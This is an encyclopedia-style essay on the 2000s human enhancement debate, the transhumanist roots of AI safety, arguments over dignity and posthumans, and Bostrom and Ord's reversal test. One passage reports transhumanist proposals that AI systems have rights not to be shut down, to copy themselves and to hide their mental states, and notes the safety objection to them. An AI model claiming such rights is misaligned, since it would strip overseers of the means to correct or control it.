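# The human enhancement debate of the 2000s and its influence on AI safety

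## Who argued about human enhancement, and which of them founded AI safety

The human enhancement debate was a dispute in bioethics and political philosophy, most active between about 1997 and 2009, over whether people should use technology to raise human capacities above the healthy normal range. The defenders of enhancement called themselves transhumanists. They held that people should be free to use technology to overcome basic biological limits, including ageing and limited intelligence, and some of them hoped for posthumans, future beings with capacities far greater than those of any present human. Transhumanists called their opponents, who had no common name, "bioconservatives", meaning people generally opposed to using technology to modify human nature, though many of those opponents never chose the label.

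During the same years, and partly inside the same organisations, a few people began the work that grew into AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the field's two most influential early writers, both sat on the board of the main transhumanist association while the enhancement debate was at its height. Through them, the field may have taken on the transhumanists' reluctance to give up any technology and their impatience with the complaint that scientists are "playing God", but their board membership alone doesn't prove it.

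### Therapy, enhancement and the science of 2000

The argument started from a distinction between therapy, which treats a disease to bring the patient back to normal, and enhancement, which takes a healthy person beyond normal. The same growth hormone injections are therapy for a child whose pituitary gland makes too little of the hormone and enhancement for a healthy child whose parents want him taller. Healthy people differ a great deal, so "normal" has no precise limits, and even Leon Kass, a leading critic of enhancement, accepted that the line between therapy and enhancement is hard to draw.

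Around 2000, the technologies under debate ranged from ones in routine use to ones that existed only in the imagination. In February 1997, scientists at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. They had put the nucleus of a ewe's udder cell into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. Nobody had done this with a human, but the same steps might produce a baby who was the genetic copy of a living person, or an embryo from which to take stem cells. Clinics already offered embryo selection, in which doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body, take a cell or two from each embryo, test for a disease gene and implant an embryo that lacks it. This method can only select from the embryos a couple has produced.

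Germline modification (later "editing") would change the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an early embryo, so that the person's descendants inherit the change. Biologists routinely did this in mice but had no method nearly precise enough for people. The evidence for life extension came from animals, such as roundworms whose lifespan doubled with a mutation in a single gene. Drugs that sharpen attention or lift mood were on the market, but most of the technologies the two sides argued about did not yet exist.

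### The critics

The critics' most official platform was the President's Council on Bioethics, which George W. Bush created by executive order on 28 November 2001 to advise him on ethical questions from biomedical science and technology. It replaced a commission that Bill Clinton had appointed. Bush chose the members himself and made Kass, a physician and biochemist at the University of Chicago, the chairman. Kass argued that enhancement threatens human dignity.

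The Council could only advise, and its members disagreed more than its reputation suggests. In its first report, *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (July 2002), all the members opposed cloning to produce children, but ten wanted a four-year moratorium on cloning embryos for research, while seven would have allowed it under regulation. *Beyond Therapy* (October 2003), its book-length report on enhancement, proposed no laws. The physician Edmund Pellegrino succeeded Kass as chair in 2005, and Barack Obama replaced the Council with a new commission in November 2009.

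Two of the Council's members became famous critics of enhancement. Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, defended a shared human nature as the basis of equal rights in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002). Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, wrote *The Case Against Perfection*, first as an essay in 2004 and then as a book. He objected to the drive for mastery that he saw behind the wish to enhance. Outside the Council, Bill McKibben, an environmentalist known for his writing on climate change, argued in *Enough* (2003) that a society can decide to stop pursuing enhancement.

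The conservative critics had a regular outlet in *The New Atlantis*, a quarterly that Eric Cohen and Adam Keiper started in Washington in 2003. Its first publisher was the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a socially conservative advocacy group. The journal took its name from a utopian tale by Francis Bacon, whom transhumanists counted among their forerunners.

The people called bioconservatives came from different political traditions. Some were religious conservatives whose main concern was the embryo. McKibben came from the environmental movement, and Jürgen Habermas, the German social theorist who attacked prenatal enhancement in *The Future of Human Nature*, came from the secular left. The label is therefore a poor guide to what any one of them believed, and an argument that refutes Kass may not apply to McKibben.

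### The transhumanists

Modern transhumanism began among the Extropians, a Californian circle around the philosopher Max More. He and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988, using a word they had coined for the opposite of entropy, and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. Their principles included "boundless expansion" and "spontaneous order". Their politics were at first plainly libertarian, though More later replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society". The institute's mailing list mattered more than its conferences. Bostrom, then a Swedish graduate student in philosophy, came from this community, as did the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and the economist Robin Hanson.

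In 1998 Bostrom and the British utilitarian David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA). They wanted an organisation that was open to transhumanists of all political views and that universities might take seriously. Its main statement of doctrine was the *Transhumanist FAQ*, which more than fifty people commented on in draft. The association published version 2.1 under Bostrom's name, with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy as his affiliation (Bostrom 2003).

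James Hughes gave the association its structure. According to Metanexus' *James Hughes*, he was a sociologist and bioethicist who taught health policy at Trinity College in Hartford, Connecticut, and wrote *Citizen Cyborg: Why Democratic Societies Must Respond to the Redesigned Human of the Future* (2004). He became the WTA's secretary after meeting with Bostrom and the philosopher Mark Walker in 2001, and its executive director in 2004. According to *Leadership changes at the WTA* (2006), he resigned as director in November 2006 to put more effort into the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank he and Bostrom had set up in 2004.

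Hughes also represented the social-democratic wing of transhumanism against the libertarian one. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, quotes a 2002 strategy paper in which Hughes urged transhumanists to leave their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and accept government action to make the new technologies safe, effective and available to all. *CGS Advocates for transhuman*, an outside briefing from the cloning controversy, says the WTA saw itself as the moderate, "liberal democratic" wing of the movement.

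The members themselves were a mixture. Hughes (2006), in *Politics of the WTA*, answered a charge that the association was socialist by publishing two polls of its membership:

| How members described their politics | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian of some kind | 23% | 22% |
| Socialist of some kind | 14% | 17% |
| Progressive, green, social democrat, US liberal or radical | 21% | 21% |
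| Not political | 15% | 12% |

Neither wing had a majority, and the two never formally broke with each other. Max More and his wife, the artist Natasha Vita-More, were honorary vice-chairs of the WTA, and the Extropy Institute was an affiliate.

In an openly hostile working paper, Gleiberman argues that the WTA, the IEET and Bostrom's later institute at Oxford were a rebranding of Extropianism that used safety to look respectable. The strategy paper does show that Hughes thought about public image. But he had belonged to the Democratic Socialists of America since 1980, so his support for state regulation was sincere.

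### From the transhumanist board to AI safety

Bostrom is the clearest case. *WTA Officers and Membership* (Hughes, 2002) lists him as chair of the interim board in January 2002, with Hughes as secretary and Pearce, Sandberg and Yudkowsky among the other members. Bostrom stayed on the board until January 2010, when he, Hughes and two others stepped down, according to a notice from the IEET (2010). He was therefore on the board in 2002 when he published the paper that defined existential risk as the risk that intelligent life from Earth will go extinct or have its potential permanently and drastically curtailed. For more than four of his years on the board, he also directed an Oxford research institute.

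The evidence for Yudkowsky is just as direct. In May 2002 the association held its first full election, with fifteen candidates from six countries for ten seats, and he kept his place. Yudkowsky (2002) circulated the result himself in *News of the World Transhumanist Association*, a bulletin that Hughes had compiled. It lists Yudkowsky as a research scientist at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The bulletin also presented human enhancement and the dangers of AI to its readers as parts of one subject. It advertises a London debate between Fukuyama and Gregory Stock, an American advocate of germline engineering, and announces a new article in the association's webzine, "Artificial Intelligence: A Worst Case Scenario".

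In 2000 Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute, the oldest organisation in AI safety, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. It began as an optimistic project to build a benevolent superintelligence, an intellect that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every field. The goal was to bring about the "Singularity", the rapid transformation that its supporters expected to follow. Gleiberman quotes a 2002 appeal to donors that calls the Singularity "a tremendously effective means of addressing human problems".

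Yudkowsky was a member of the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) but had reservations about it. In *WTA anti-Transhumanist Views?*, he warned that he would leave if its position papers began to treat the Singularity as "passivist millennialism", roughly the belief that people need only wait for salvation. He added that Hughes was only one person, and that he himself associated the WTA more with Bostrom. Still, *WTA News December 16, 2002* lists the three men together for the Transvision conference at Yale in June 2003. Bostrom spoke there on "Our Human and Posthuman Dignity", a reply to the critics, according to *Papers at Transvision 2003 USA, June 27-29, Yale*.

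Three of the nine people on the January 2002 board (Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky) went on to work on AI risk at the two institutes that did most to start the field. Hughes and Pearce were equally prominent transhumanists but founded no AI safety organisation.

### Enhancement ethics at the Future of Humanity Institute

The second of those institutes was Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom founded in 2005 and directed until it closed in 2024. Its first money came from James Martin, a technology writer and philanthropist, through what is now the Oxford Martin School. Martin believed this was a "make or break century" for humanity, a wider concern than enhancement. The direct funding ended in 2012, according to the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute*.

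Enhancement nevertheless took up a large part of the early work. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, says that the first major project was ENHANCE, which was EU-funded and ran from 2006 to 2008, and that the ethics of enhancement was "a major focus" for the first few years. He is an insider and warns that his history is not unbiased, but other records support his account. The entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research grants, describes a project with the same aims. Coordinated by Bristol, it was to study the use of new technologies "beyond the purpose of therapy" in cognition, mood, sport and life extension. Oxford's share was cognition. A transhumanist blogger, in *eu enhance project* (2006), was amazed to find European officials so far ahead of North American ones.

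Enhancement was also part of the early work of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). In his speech at the opening, Bostrom named three lines of work: human enhancement, global catastrophic risks, and methods for studying very large questions. An independent chronology, the *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, lists four research fellows who joined in 2006. Rebecca Roache worked on the ethics of enhancement, Sandberg took part in ENHANCE, Rafaela Hillerbrand worked on decisions under risk, and Nicholas Shackel worked on theoretical ethics. The Program on the Ethics of the New Biosciences' *BEP Newsletter* (2006) announced weekly graduate seminars as relevant to FHI, and their summer topics included the moral status of the embryo and cognitive enhancement. In 2011 the institute's most cited article was still Bostrom and Sandberg's survey of cognitive enhancement.

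The ENHANCE grant is good evidence that FHI took part in the enhancement debate, but weaker evidence that its members thought enhancement was the most important topic. Sandberg calls enhancement "a natural fit" for the institute, but he also recalls that money was short in those years and that researchers sometimes took on less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". The staff had to produce the reports promised for ENHANCE, and they used the project to support work on questions they cared about more.

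FHI took up AI safety after enhancement, and many of the same people worked on both. By about 2010 the enhancement work was winding down, because the academic debate had settled into fixed positions and catastrophic risks and AI looked more urgent. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI held its first conference explicitly on AI in January 2011 and hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

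### Those who came from elsewhere

Many later figures came to AI safety by a different route. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence, first appears in FHI's history as the keynote speaker at a conference in Oxford in September 2013. Jan Leike, who did technical safety work with FHI researchers in 2016 and later co-led a safety team at OpenAI, trained in the theory of reinforcement learning. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had spent their careers on neural networks before they began to warn the public about AI in 2023. None of the four was on the WTA boards of 2002 or among the newly elected directors announced in the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Congratulations to the New Humanity+ Board* (2009). If they hold attitudes that people trace to the enhancement debate, membership in its organisations does not explain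 why, though they could have picked up transhumanist ideas by reading Bostrom.

### Timeline, 1997 to 2009

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 1997 | The Roslin Institute announces Dolly, the cloned sheep |
| 1998 | Bostrom and Pearce found the World Transhumanist Association |
| 2000 | Yudkowsky co-founds the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence |
| November 2001 | Bush creates the President's Council on Bioethics |
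| 2002 | Fukuyama publishes *Our Posthuman Future*; Bostrom publishes his definition of existential risk; WTA members elect Bostrom, Hughes and Yudkowsky to the board |
| 2003 | McKibben publishes *Enough*; *The New Atlantis* begins; the President's Council issues *Beyond Therapy* |
| 2004 | Sandel publishes his essay against perfection; Hughes publishes *Citizen Cyborg*; the IEET opens |
| 2005 | Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute; Kass leaves the chair of the President's Council |
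| 2006 | ENHANCE starts; Hanson launches the blog *Overcoming Bias* with FHI's support, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky write for it |
| 2008 | FHI holds a conference on global catastrophic risks, with Yudkowsky among the speakers |
| January 2009 | Julian Savulescu and Bostrom publish the collection *Human Enhancement*; the WTA is by now using the name Humanity+ |
| February 2009 | LessWrong, a forum on rationality that grew out of *Overcoming Bias*, opens |
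| November 2009 | Obama replaces the President's Council |

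## Whether enhancement threatens human dignity

The critics' most general objection to enhancement was that it threatens human dignity. Sometimes they used "dignity" to mean moral status, which entitles every human being, however weak or dull, to basic respect and equal rights. At other times they meant excellence, the quality people admire in someone who bears a misfortune calmly. Kass drew much the same distinction in a lecture after he had left the chair of the President's Council. According to Ronald Bailey's account in Reason's *On Human Dignity*, Kass separated the worth of human life as such from the flourishing of a life lived well, and said that human dignity needs both. A technology could damage either one alone; a drug that made people shallow, for example, might leave all their rights intact. Fukuyama's argument mostly concerns status, and Kass's mostly concerns excellence.

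### Fukuyama's argument from equal rights

In 2004 the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked eight intellectuals which idea would most endanger humanity if people embraced it, and Fukuyama named transhumanism. He had made the full case two years earlier in *Our Posthuman Future*. By human nature he meant the behaviour and characteristics that are typical of the species and come from genes, not upbringing. He used the name "Factor X" for the essence that remains when one takes away a person's looks, class, skin colour and talents. Factor X is no single ability. It is the whole combination of moral choice, reason, language, sociability, emotion and consciousness, and every human being has a genetic endowment for developing it. The argument runs as follows:

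1. Liberal democracies give people equal rights, although people are plainly unequal in intelligence, strength and beauty.
2. Equal rights therefore need a basis in something that all humans share and that matters more than these differences.
3. That shared thing is Factor X, which depends on the genetic endowment common to the species.
4. Biotechnology can alter the endowment, and may do so in some people and not in others.
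5. So biotechnology endangers the basis of equal rights.

Bostrom (2004), in *Transhumanism*, replied that Fukuyama's argument makes three assumptions: that a unique human essence exists, that only beings who have it deserve equal rights, and that enhancement would remove it. He doubted that such an essence exists, because the human gene pool is always changing, but he gave more weight to his objections to the other two assumptions. Rights don't require a narrowly human essence, since nobody would deny moral status to a visitor from outer space with consciousness and moral agency like ours just because she lacked human genes. If Fukuyama defined the essence more broadly, say as the capacity for moral agency, the visitor would have it too, but so would enhanced humans, because a longer life or a better memory doesn't take that capacity away.

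This is a good reply to the claim that enhanced people would have no equal rights. It works less well against a political version of the argument, which is probably stronger. In that version, liberal democracy depends on a widespread belief that people are fundamentally alike. Enhanced people who know they were designed to be different might stop believing this, and so might their neighbours, whatever philosophers can show about where rights come from. To make this argument, Fukuyama would need to predict how people will behave, but he would not need a metaphysics of essences.

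Bostrom (2005) addressed the prediction in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*. He thought Fukuyama was treating moral recognition as a fixed quantity, so that new beings could gain it only if someone else lost it. Western societies have extended full status to men without property, to women and to non-white people without taking it from anyone else. This history is encouraging, but all those people had the same range of abilities as the men who already held rights, and reformers often won by pointing that out. No society has yet admitted a group far more capable than its existing citizens.

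Bostrom also described his opponents as wanting broad global bans on enhancement. That is a little unfair to Fukuyama, whose main proposal was for regulators who would separate technologies that help people flourish from those that threaten human dignity.

### Kass, repugnance and *Beyond Therapy*

Kass published "The Wisdom of Repugnance", an essay against human cloning, in *The New Republic* in June 1997, a few months after the announcement of Dolly the sheep. He claimed that revulsion sometimes expresses a wisdom that people can't fully put into words. Nearly everyone is certain that incest between a father and his grown daughter is wrong, even if both consent, but hardly anyone can give an argument that accounts for so much certainty. Kass thought the common horror at cloning was of this kind. He admitted that revulsion is not an argument and that people have grown used to things that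 once revolted them, but he concluded that those who want to override a deep and widespread repugnance should carry the burden of proof.

Kass needs some way to tell revulsion at a real wrong from revulsion at something unfamiliar. Many people once felt the same horror at interracial marriage. Bostrom (2005) gives a case closer to cloning. In the 1970s, critics wrongly predicted that children conceived by in vitro fertilisation would suffer severe psychological harm on learning that they came from a test tube. Bostrom later explained many such reactions as status quo bias, a preference for things as they are without other good reason. Kass also argued, separately from revulsion, that a cloned child would grow up in the shadow of someone who had already lived with the same genes, and that her parents would have made her to a pattern. If those reasons are good, they provide most of the case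 against cloning, and the revulsion is a sign that there may be a wrong to look for.

The Council's *Beyond Therapy* relied much less on revulsion. Its main chapters cover four possible aims of biotechnology: better children, superior performance, ageless bodies and happy souls. Kass and his colleagues discussed safety, unequal access and social pressure, then asked what would still be troubling if those problems were solved. Part of their answer was respect for talents and children as gifts, which became Sandel's central theme. Another part was enhancement's effect on a person's own activity. An athlete who trains can see how her effort makes her faster, but a drug works by a process she neither takes part in nor understands, so the result seems less her own. The report also describes a man who sees a murder and immediately takes a drug that blunts the memory. He later wrongly recalls the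 murder as an ordinary event.

These objections succeed only if the worth of an achievement or a feeling depends on how the person came by it, and if enhancement usually replaces the effort or the fitting response. Most people would accept the first condition, but whether the second holds depends on the case. A student who takes a stimulant, for example, still has to learn the chemistry.

The two camps disagreed less on this question than their rhetoric suggested. In *Dignity and Enhancement*, Bostrom (2008) compared three people who stay calm under stress. One was born with a calm temperament, one became calm through long psychological growth, and one takes the antidepressant Paxil. He agreed that the growth may add dignity of its own. But he argued that if the person on Paxil chose it after reflection, uses it consistently and regards her calm self as the person she wants to be, her calm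 may be more authentically hers than if she had been born with it.

Kass also predicted that technical mastery of human nature would inevitably end in "utter dehumanization". His best-known illustration was Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Bostrom and Bailey both replied that Huxley's characters are less than human because a totalitarian government has deliberately stunted them. Bostrom added in 2008 that Kass had no theory or data to support calling this outcome "inevitable".

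A society might come to resemble Huxley's *Brave New World* without a dictator, though the claim that enhancement makes this inevitable is unsupported. The New Atlantis' *Humanism and Transhumanism* describes how enhanced people could set the standard for jobs and status, forcing everyone else to keep up. Bostrom's safeguard against Huxley's world was to leave each person free to accept or refuse enhancement, but that gives little protection from this pressure. The essay also argues that people come to know themselves partly by struggling with bodies and circumstances they didn't choose, and that someone who can order a new body like a car from a dealer has less to struggle with.

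### Whether posthumans would endanger everyone else

Bostrom's 2005 article separates the fear that becoming posthuman would degrade a person from the fear that posthumans would threaten ordinary humans. The two fears are distinct because someone might admire posthumans and still be afraid of them.

George Annas, a health lawyer at Boston University, was the best-known writer on the threat to ordinary humans from posthumans. In 2002 he, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi proposed an international treaty that would treat human cloning and inheritable genetic modification as crimes against humanity. They expected posthumans to see ordinary people as inferior and fit for slavery or slaughter, and thought ordinary people might attack first to save themselves. This would happen only if modification produced two separate groups and the law failed to keep the peace between them.

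Bostrom questioned both conditions. He expected a continuum of people with different modifications, overlapping with those who had none, and noted that modern societies already protect weak citizens from strong ones. The tallest 90% of the population could in principle band together and kill the shortest 10%, yet they don't. This comparison helps rebut the view that a possible coalition is a likely one, but it is less relevant to a group powerful enough not to need the others or fear their police.

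Bostrom acknowledges the difficulty a few lines later, when he considers a being, or a small group of beings, capable of taking over the planet. He suggests that the prospect of superintelligent machines might raise this concern "perhaps in a few decades". He says that the creator of such a being would have an obligation to ensure that it was humane, and that an AI programmer should have to make a strong case that launching a supposedly friendly superintelligence would be safer than the alternative. So by 2005 Bostrom already took seriously the fear of being overpowered by AI, though he thought the same fear about enhanced people was exaggerated. He put the burden of proof on the builder because of the size of the danger, whereas Kass had put it on the cloners because of a moral intuition. Yudkowsky is among the people Bostrom thanks for comments.

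Other transhumanists were less sure than Bostrom that humans and posthumans would get along. *Transhumanists as Nihilists* (Reynolds 2008) cited the World Transhumanist Association's third survey of its members, in which only 46% agreed that humans and posthumans would be able to coexist in one society and polity. Reynolds, a critic, inferred that a majority foresaw serious conflict. The figure doesn't show this, because members who were undecided, or who expected everybody to become posthuman, might also have declined to agree.

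### Hughes and citizenship for persons

Bostrom had argued that enhancement need not destroy equal rights. In *Citizen Cyborg*, Hughes argued that these rights, and citizenship itself, should depend on personhood rather than human nature. Personhood here means roughly being aware of oneself and having wishes and plans for one's life. An enhanced person is still a person, so on his view enhancement cannot undermine her citizenship. Hughes (2007), in *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views*, presents this as extending to species the ordinary logic of liberal democracy, which already regards race and gender as irrelevant to moral standing.

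Religious conservatives saw a weakness in this theory of personhood at once. First Things' *Should Machines One Day Be Given the Right to Vote* (2005) objected that Hughes would class some humans with severe cognitive disabilities as "sentient property" while he considered votes for machines. The article is hostile, but it is right that the theory leaves some humans out. Hughes himself says that personhood ethics endorses rights for great apes and robots but not for foetuses or the brain-dead. The main advantage of Fukuyama's appeal to the species is that it covers every living human without further argument. Bostrom avoided the problem by suggesting that foetuses and patients with late-stage Alzheimer's disease were perhaps a separate question. A defence of the capacities view is incomplete without them, because they are the cases where judging by capacities differs most from judging by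 species.

One later proposal tries to keep the advantages of both views. Porter (2017), in *Bioethics and Transhumanism*, describes the philosopher Joseph Vukov's criterion that an individual is a person if and only if it belongs to a natural kind that normally has some advanced cognitive capacity. In Vukov's sense, a member of a natural kind cannot leave it without ceasing to exist, and the kind has a normal way of functioning, so a dog can be impaired but a circle can't. A human with severe brain damage is therefore a person, because humans normally reason. The criterion also allows for a sophisticated robot to be a person. Porter still worries about who decides what counts as "advanced". Posthumans as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above beetles might set the standard higher than any human could meet.

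Hughes knew that a theory of rights wouldn't make enhanced and unenhanced people care about each other. In IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, he complained that libertarian transhumanists had little interest in solidarity between "posthumans" and "normals".

### Bostrom and Rubin in the Council's own book

The two camps engaged each other directly in March 2008, when the President's Council published *Human Dignity and Bioethics*, a collection of commissioned essays that included Bostrom's *Dignity and Enhancement*. The psychologist Steven Pinker attacked the collection in *The stupidity of dignity*, which treated "dignity" as a label for the Council's general unease about biotechnology. Bostrom supported enhancement far more strongly than most of the other contributors, but he took the concept of dignity seriously.

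Bostrom wrote about what he called "Dignity as a Quality", an excellence that comes in degrees, rather than equal moral status, which he called "Human Dignity". He drew on Aurel Kolnai, a Hungarian-born philosopher who connected dignity with composure, serenity and resistance to outside interference. Kolnai found dignity in cats, elephants and the bare plateau of Old Castile, so there is no obvious reason why posthumans couldn't have it. Bostrom argued that enhancement could raise or lower this quality. Better self-control would probably raise it, but a greatly increased capacity for empathy might lower it by upsetting a person's composure in a world with so much suffering. Motives also matter, since someone who takes a drug for concentration because of a slick advertisement acts without dignity, as does someone who refuses it out of prejudice or laziness.

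Charles Rubin, a political scientist at Duquesne University, wrote the reply in the same volume, which The New Atlantis republished as *Commentary on Bostrom* (2008). He argued that Kolnai's idea of dignity does not support Bostrom's case. For Kolnai, the most important part of dignity is being able to endure what one gets, without necessarily coming to like it. Bostrom's essay closes with an imagined "Plastic World", whose inhabitants have almost unlimited power over themselves and their surroundings. Rubin objected that such people would have nothing they were obliged to endure. George Orwell had doubted that people in a highly mechanised society would keep godlike bodies once they no longer needed strength, and Rubin argued that posthumans would lose self-restraint in the same way. A king who shows mercy usually has some outside reason, such as religious duty or the thought that his luck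 may turn, and Rubin asked what reason posthumans would have to restrain themselves.

Part of Rubin's reply is unconvincing. Bostrom worries that the perfect Bayesian has arguably surrendered some of her autonomy to an algorithm, yet Rubin says that Bostrom's posthumans will be "Bayesian rationalists" with no convictions, only revisable beliefs. It also matters little that Kolnai would have disliked transhumanism, since Bostrom could accept Kolnai's description of dignity and reject his politics.

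The larger problem is that Rubin never says how much necessity dignity requires. Medicine has already removed much of what earlier generations had to endure, including the deaths of many of their children, and nobody wants those deaths back for the sake of dignity. Posthumans would still have to deal with one another and with a past they couldn't change. Rubin would have to show that these limits are too few for dignity and that today's limits are about right.

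Bostrom had no good answer to how powerful beings could be restrained. Some of them may find dignity an attractive ideal, but it would not stop those who don't. In 2005 he had said that the creator of an overwhelmingly powerful being must make sure of its character, but he did not explain how. Much of the later work in AI safety is about this problem. Because he wrote only about excellence, the essay also leaves Fukuyama's question about equal status open.

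### From posthumans to machines

If moral status depends on what a being can do and feel, and not on its origin, then a machine could have it. The transhumanists accepted this conclusion. Bostrom wrote in a 2001 note that the material a mind runs on has no moral significance if it makes no difference to function or consciousness (quoted in Harris, *The History of AI Rights Research*, 2022). In a 2005 article he called for legal rights for all who need them, "flesh or silicon". The Transhumanist Declaration, the World Transhumanist Association's founding statement, also advocates "the well-being of all sentience" and names artificial intellects alongside humans, posthumans and non-human animals.

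The association also surveyed its members in 2004 and 2005, receiving more than 1,100 responses in total. According to Hughes, the share of Americans among respondents was close to the 45% in the membership as a whole. In 2005, 81% said that their ethical code included the well-being of all sentient beings, including artificial intellects. On a narrower question about rights, 70% supported human rights for robots that think and feel like human beings and "aren't a threat to human beings", according to Harris, who cites a 2005 report by Hughes. This level of agreement isn't surprising, since the respondents had joined an association with the principle in its declaration. The condition about threats is more informative, because it means that the 70% had not agreed to rights for a dangerous machine.

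Some transhumanists went further and proposed a list of rights for artificial intellects, including rights not to be shut down against their will, to copy themselves, and to conceal their internal mental states. Wesley J. Smith, whom Bostrom had listed as a bioconservative, attacked the list because he believes that humans have a special moral status (Smith 2012). Anyone concerned with safety would object instead that these rights would take away the main means of controlling a machine that turned out to be dangerous.

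Concern for machines passed into writing on AI risk. Harris traces the term "mind crime", meaning the killing of sentient simulations, to Bostrom and his associates, and notes that Bostrom and Yudkowsky still expressed moral concern for sentient AI in 2014. But the enhancement debate was only one possible source of this concern. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote about the "civil rights of robots" in 1964, and others worked on legal rights for machines in the 1980s and 1990s with little or no contact with transhumanists.

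Granting moral status to conscious machines does not imply that AI should replace humans. It means people should treat such machines in certain ways if they exist, but leaves open whether anyone should build them. Humans would also keep their own status, so killing or enslaving them to make room for machines would be as wrong on Bostrom's view as on Fukuyama's. Welcoming replacement requires the further belief that only the amount or quality of valuable life matters, regardless of whose life it is. A person can accept equal status for machines and still reject that belief.

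However, one simple objection to replacing humans is not available on the capacities view. Suppose humans gradually had fewer children and peacefully left the world to machines. Fukuyama could object that the successors weren't human, but Bostrom and Hughes would need another objection, such as that people hadn't really consented, or that the machines felt nothing or cared about nothing worthwhile.

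## The reversal test and the charge of status quo bias

Critics of enhancement gave different reasons, but most wanted human abilities to stay roughly where they are. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a way to find out whether such a preference rests on reasons or only on a liking for what is familiar. Toby Ord was an Oxford philosopher who later wrote a well-known book on existential risk. He and Bostrom imagined a safe and affordable method of raising human intelligence and asked only whether its long-term consequences would be good on balance. They left open whether the method might be wrong for other reasons, such as violating somebody's rights.

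Nobody can rigorously work out the consequences of human enhancement, so people have to rely on intuition. Bostrom and Ord suspected that status quo bias, the irrational preference for things as they are, distorts these intuitions.

### The psychological evidence

In one well-known experiment, researchers randomly gave students either a decorated mug or a large bar of Swiss chocolate, then let them trade. About 90% kept what they had, although about half should have received the gift they liked less. Bostrom and Ord admit that keeping the gift may not have been a mistake, since the students might have grown fond of their mugs.

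They gave more weight to studies in which fondness is a less likely explanation. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser asked people to imagine inheriting money and choosing among four investments. When some participants were told that much of the money was already in one of the four, and that moving it would cost almost nothing, that investment became much more popular. A survey of electricity customers in California found the same pattern. Among customers with a very reliable supply, 60.2% preferred to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that other group, 58.3% preferred to keep their less reliable service, and 5.8% wanted the reliable one.

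Status quo bias seems to arise partly because people weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease that would kill 600 people and asked participants to choose between a safe programme and a gamble. When the safe programme was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% chose it when it was described as letting 400 die. Most changes bring both gains and losses, so anyone who counts the losses too heavily will keep the status quo too often.

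These findings concern purchases and short puzzles, and a philosopher who has thought about enhancement for years might be less prone to the error. Bostrom and Ord treat them only as grounds for suspecting bias, and they want a separate test to confirm it.

### Peaks and slopes

The reversal test starts from the question of whether it would be good to lower human intelligence by some safe method. Most people who oppose raising it would oppose this too, which commits them to thinking that the present average is a local optimum, a point from which a small step in either direction makes things worse. Under the test, anyone who thinks that changing a parameter in either direction would be bad overall has the burden of explaining why no change to it could improve matters. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

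To illustrate the logic with an invented example, let *x* be the level of some trait on a scale from 0 to 10, and let *V(x)* = 100 − (*x* − 7)² be the goodness of the consequences. *V(x)* rises to a single peak at *x* = 7 and then falls.

| Present level | Value one step down | Value of staying | Value one step up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91 | 96 | 99 |
| 7 | 99 | 100 | 99 |

If the curve peaks at 7 and society is at 5, an objector who says that both 4 and 6 would be worse is wrong about 6. If society is already at 7, she is right that a move either way would be worse, and she passes the test once she can explain why the peak is there. Most points on a curve are not peaks, so without some special reason it would be a coincidence if the present level were one.

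Some critics of enhancement pass the reversal test without having to argue that the present level of a trait is the best one. Sandel thought it would be bad for parents to have more control over what their children are like, but he also seemed to think they already have too much, so he wanted them to have less. The President's Council was in a weaker position on lifespan. In *Beyond Therapy* it worried that much longer lives might be worth less, and wondered whether lives were already too long. It then said that it would not favour shorter lives, denied that the present lifespan was ideal, and dropped the subject. Bostrom and Ord reasonably asked for an argument to support this position.

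### Four defences of the present level

One defence of the status quo is that evolution may have already put a trait at its best value. If a larger or smaller heart had served our ancestors better, natural selection would probably have produced one, so the burden of proof is on anyone who says that the average heart is the wrong size. This defence succeeds when the trait does the same job now as in the Stone Age, the trade-offs haven't changed, evolution had time to find the best value, and what helped people to reproduce also helps them to live well. Bostrom and Ord thought that intelligence fails these conditions. A bigger brain once used up scarce food and made birth more dangerous, but food is now plentiful and surgeons can perform caesareans. Bostrom later developed the evolutionary argument with Sandberg in a paper on the "wisdom of nature". *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023)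 extends the defence to status quo bias itself and suggests that such inborn inclinations probably have some lasting adaptive value. The same conditions apply to that bias, and caution that suited small bands of hunters may not suit decisions about medicine.

The disruption caused by a change can also outweigh its benefits. The metric system is better than American units, yet the United States may be right not to switch. Bostrom and Ord use height as an enhancement example. If everyone became four inches taller, clothes, buildings and vehicles would no longer fit, and nobody would gain much. Someone who opposes extra height for this reason can pass the reversal test even if they admit that the present average has no special merit. Bostrom and Ord expected higher intelligence to cause some disruption too, such as the need for new school curricula, but only once, while the benefits would be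 permanent.

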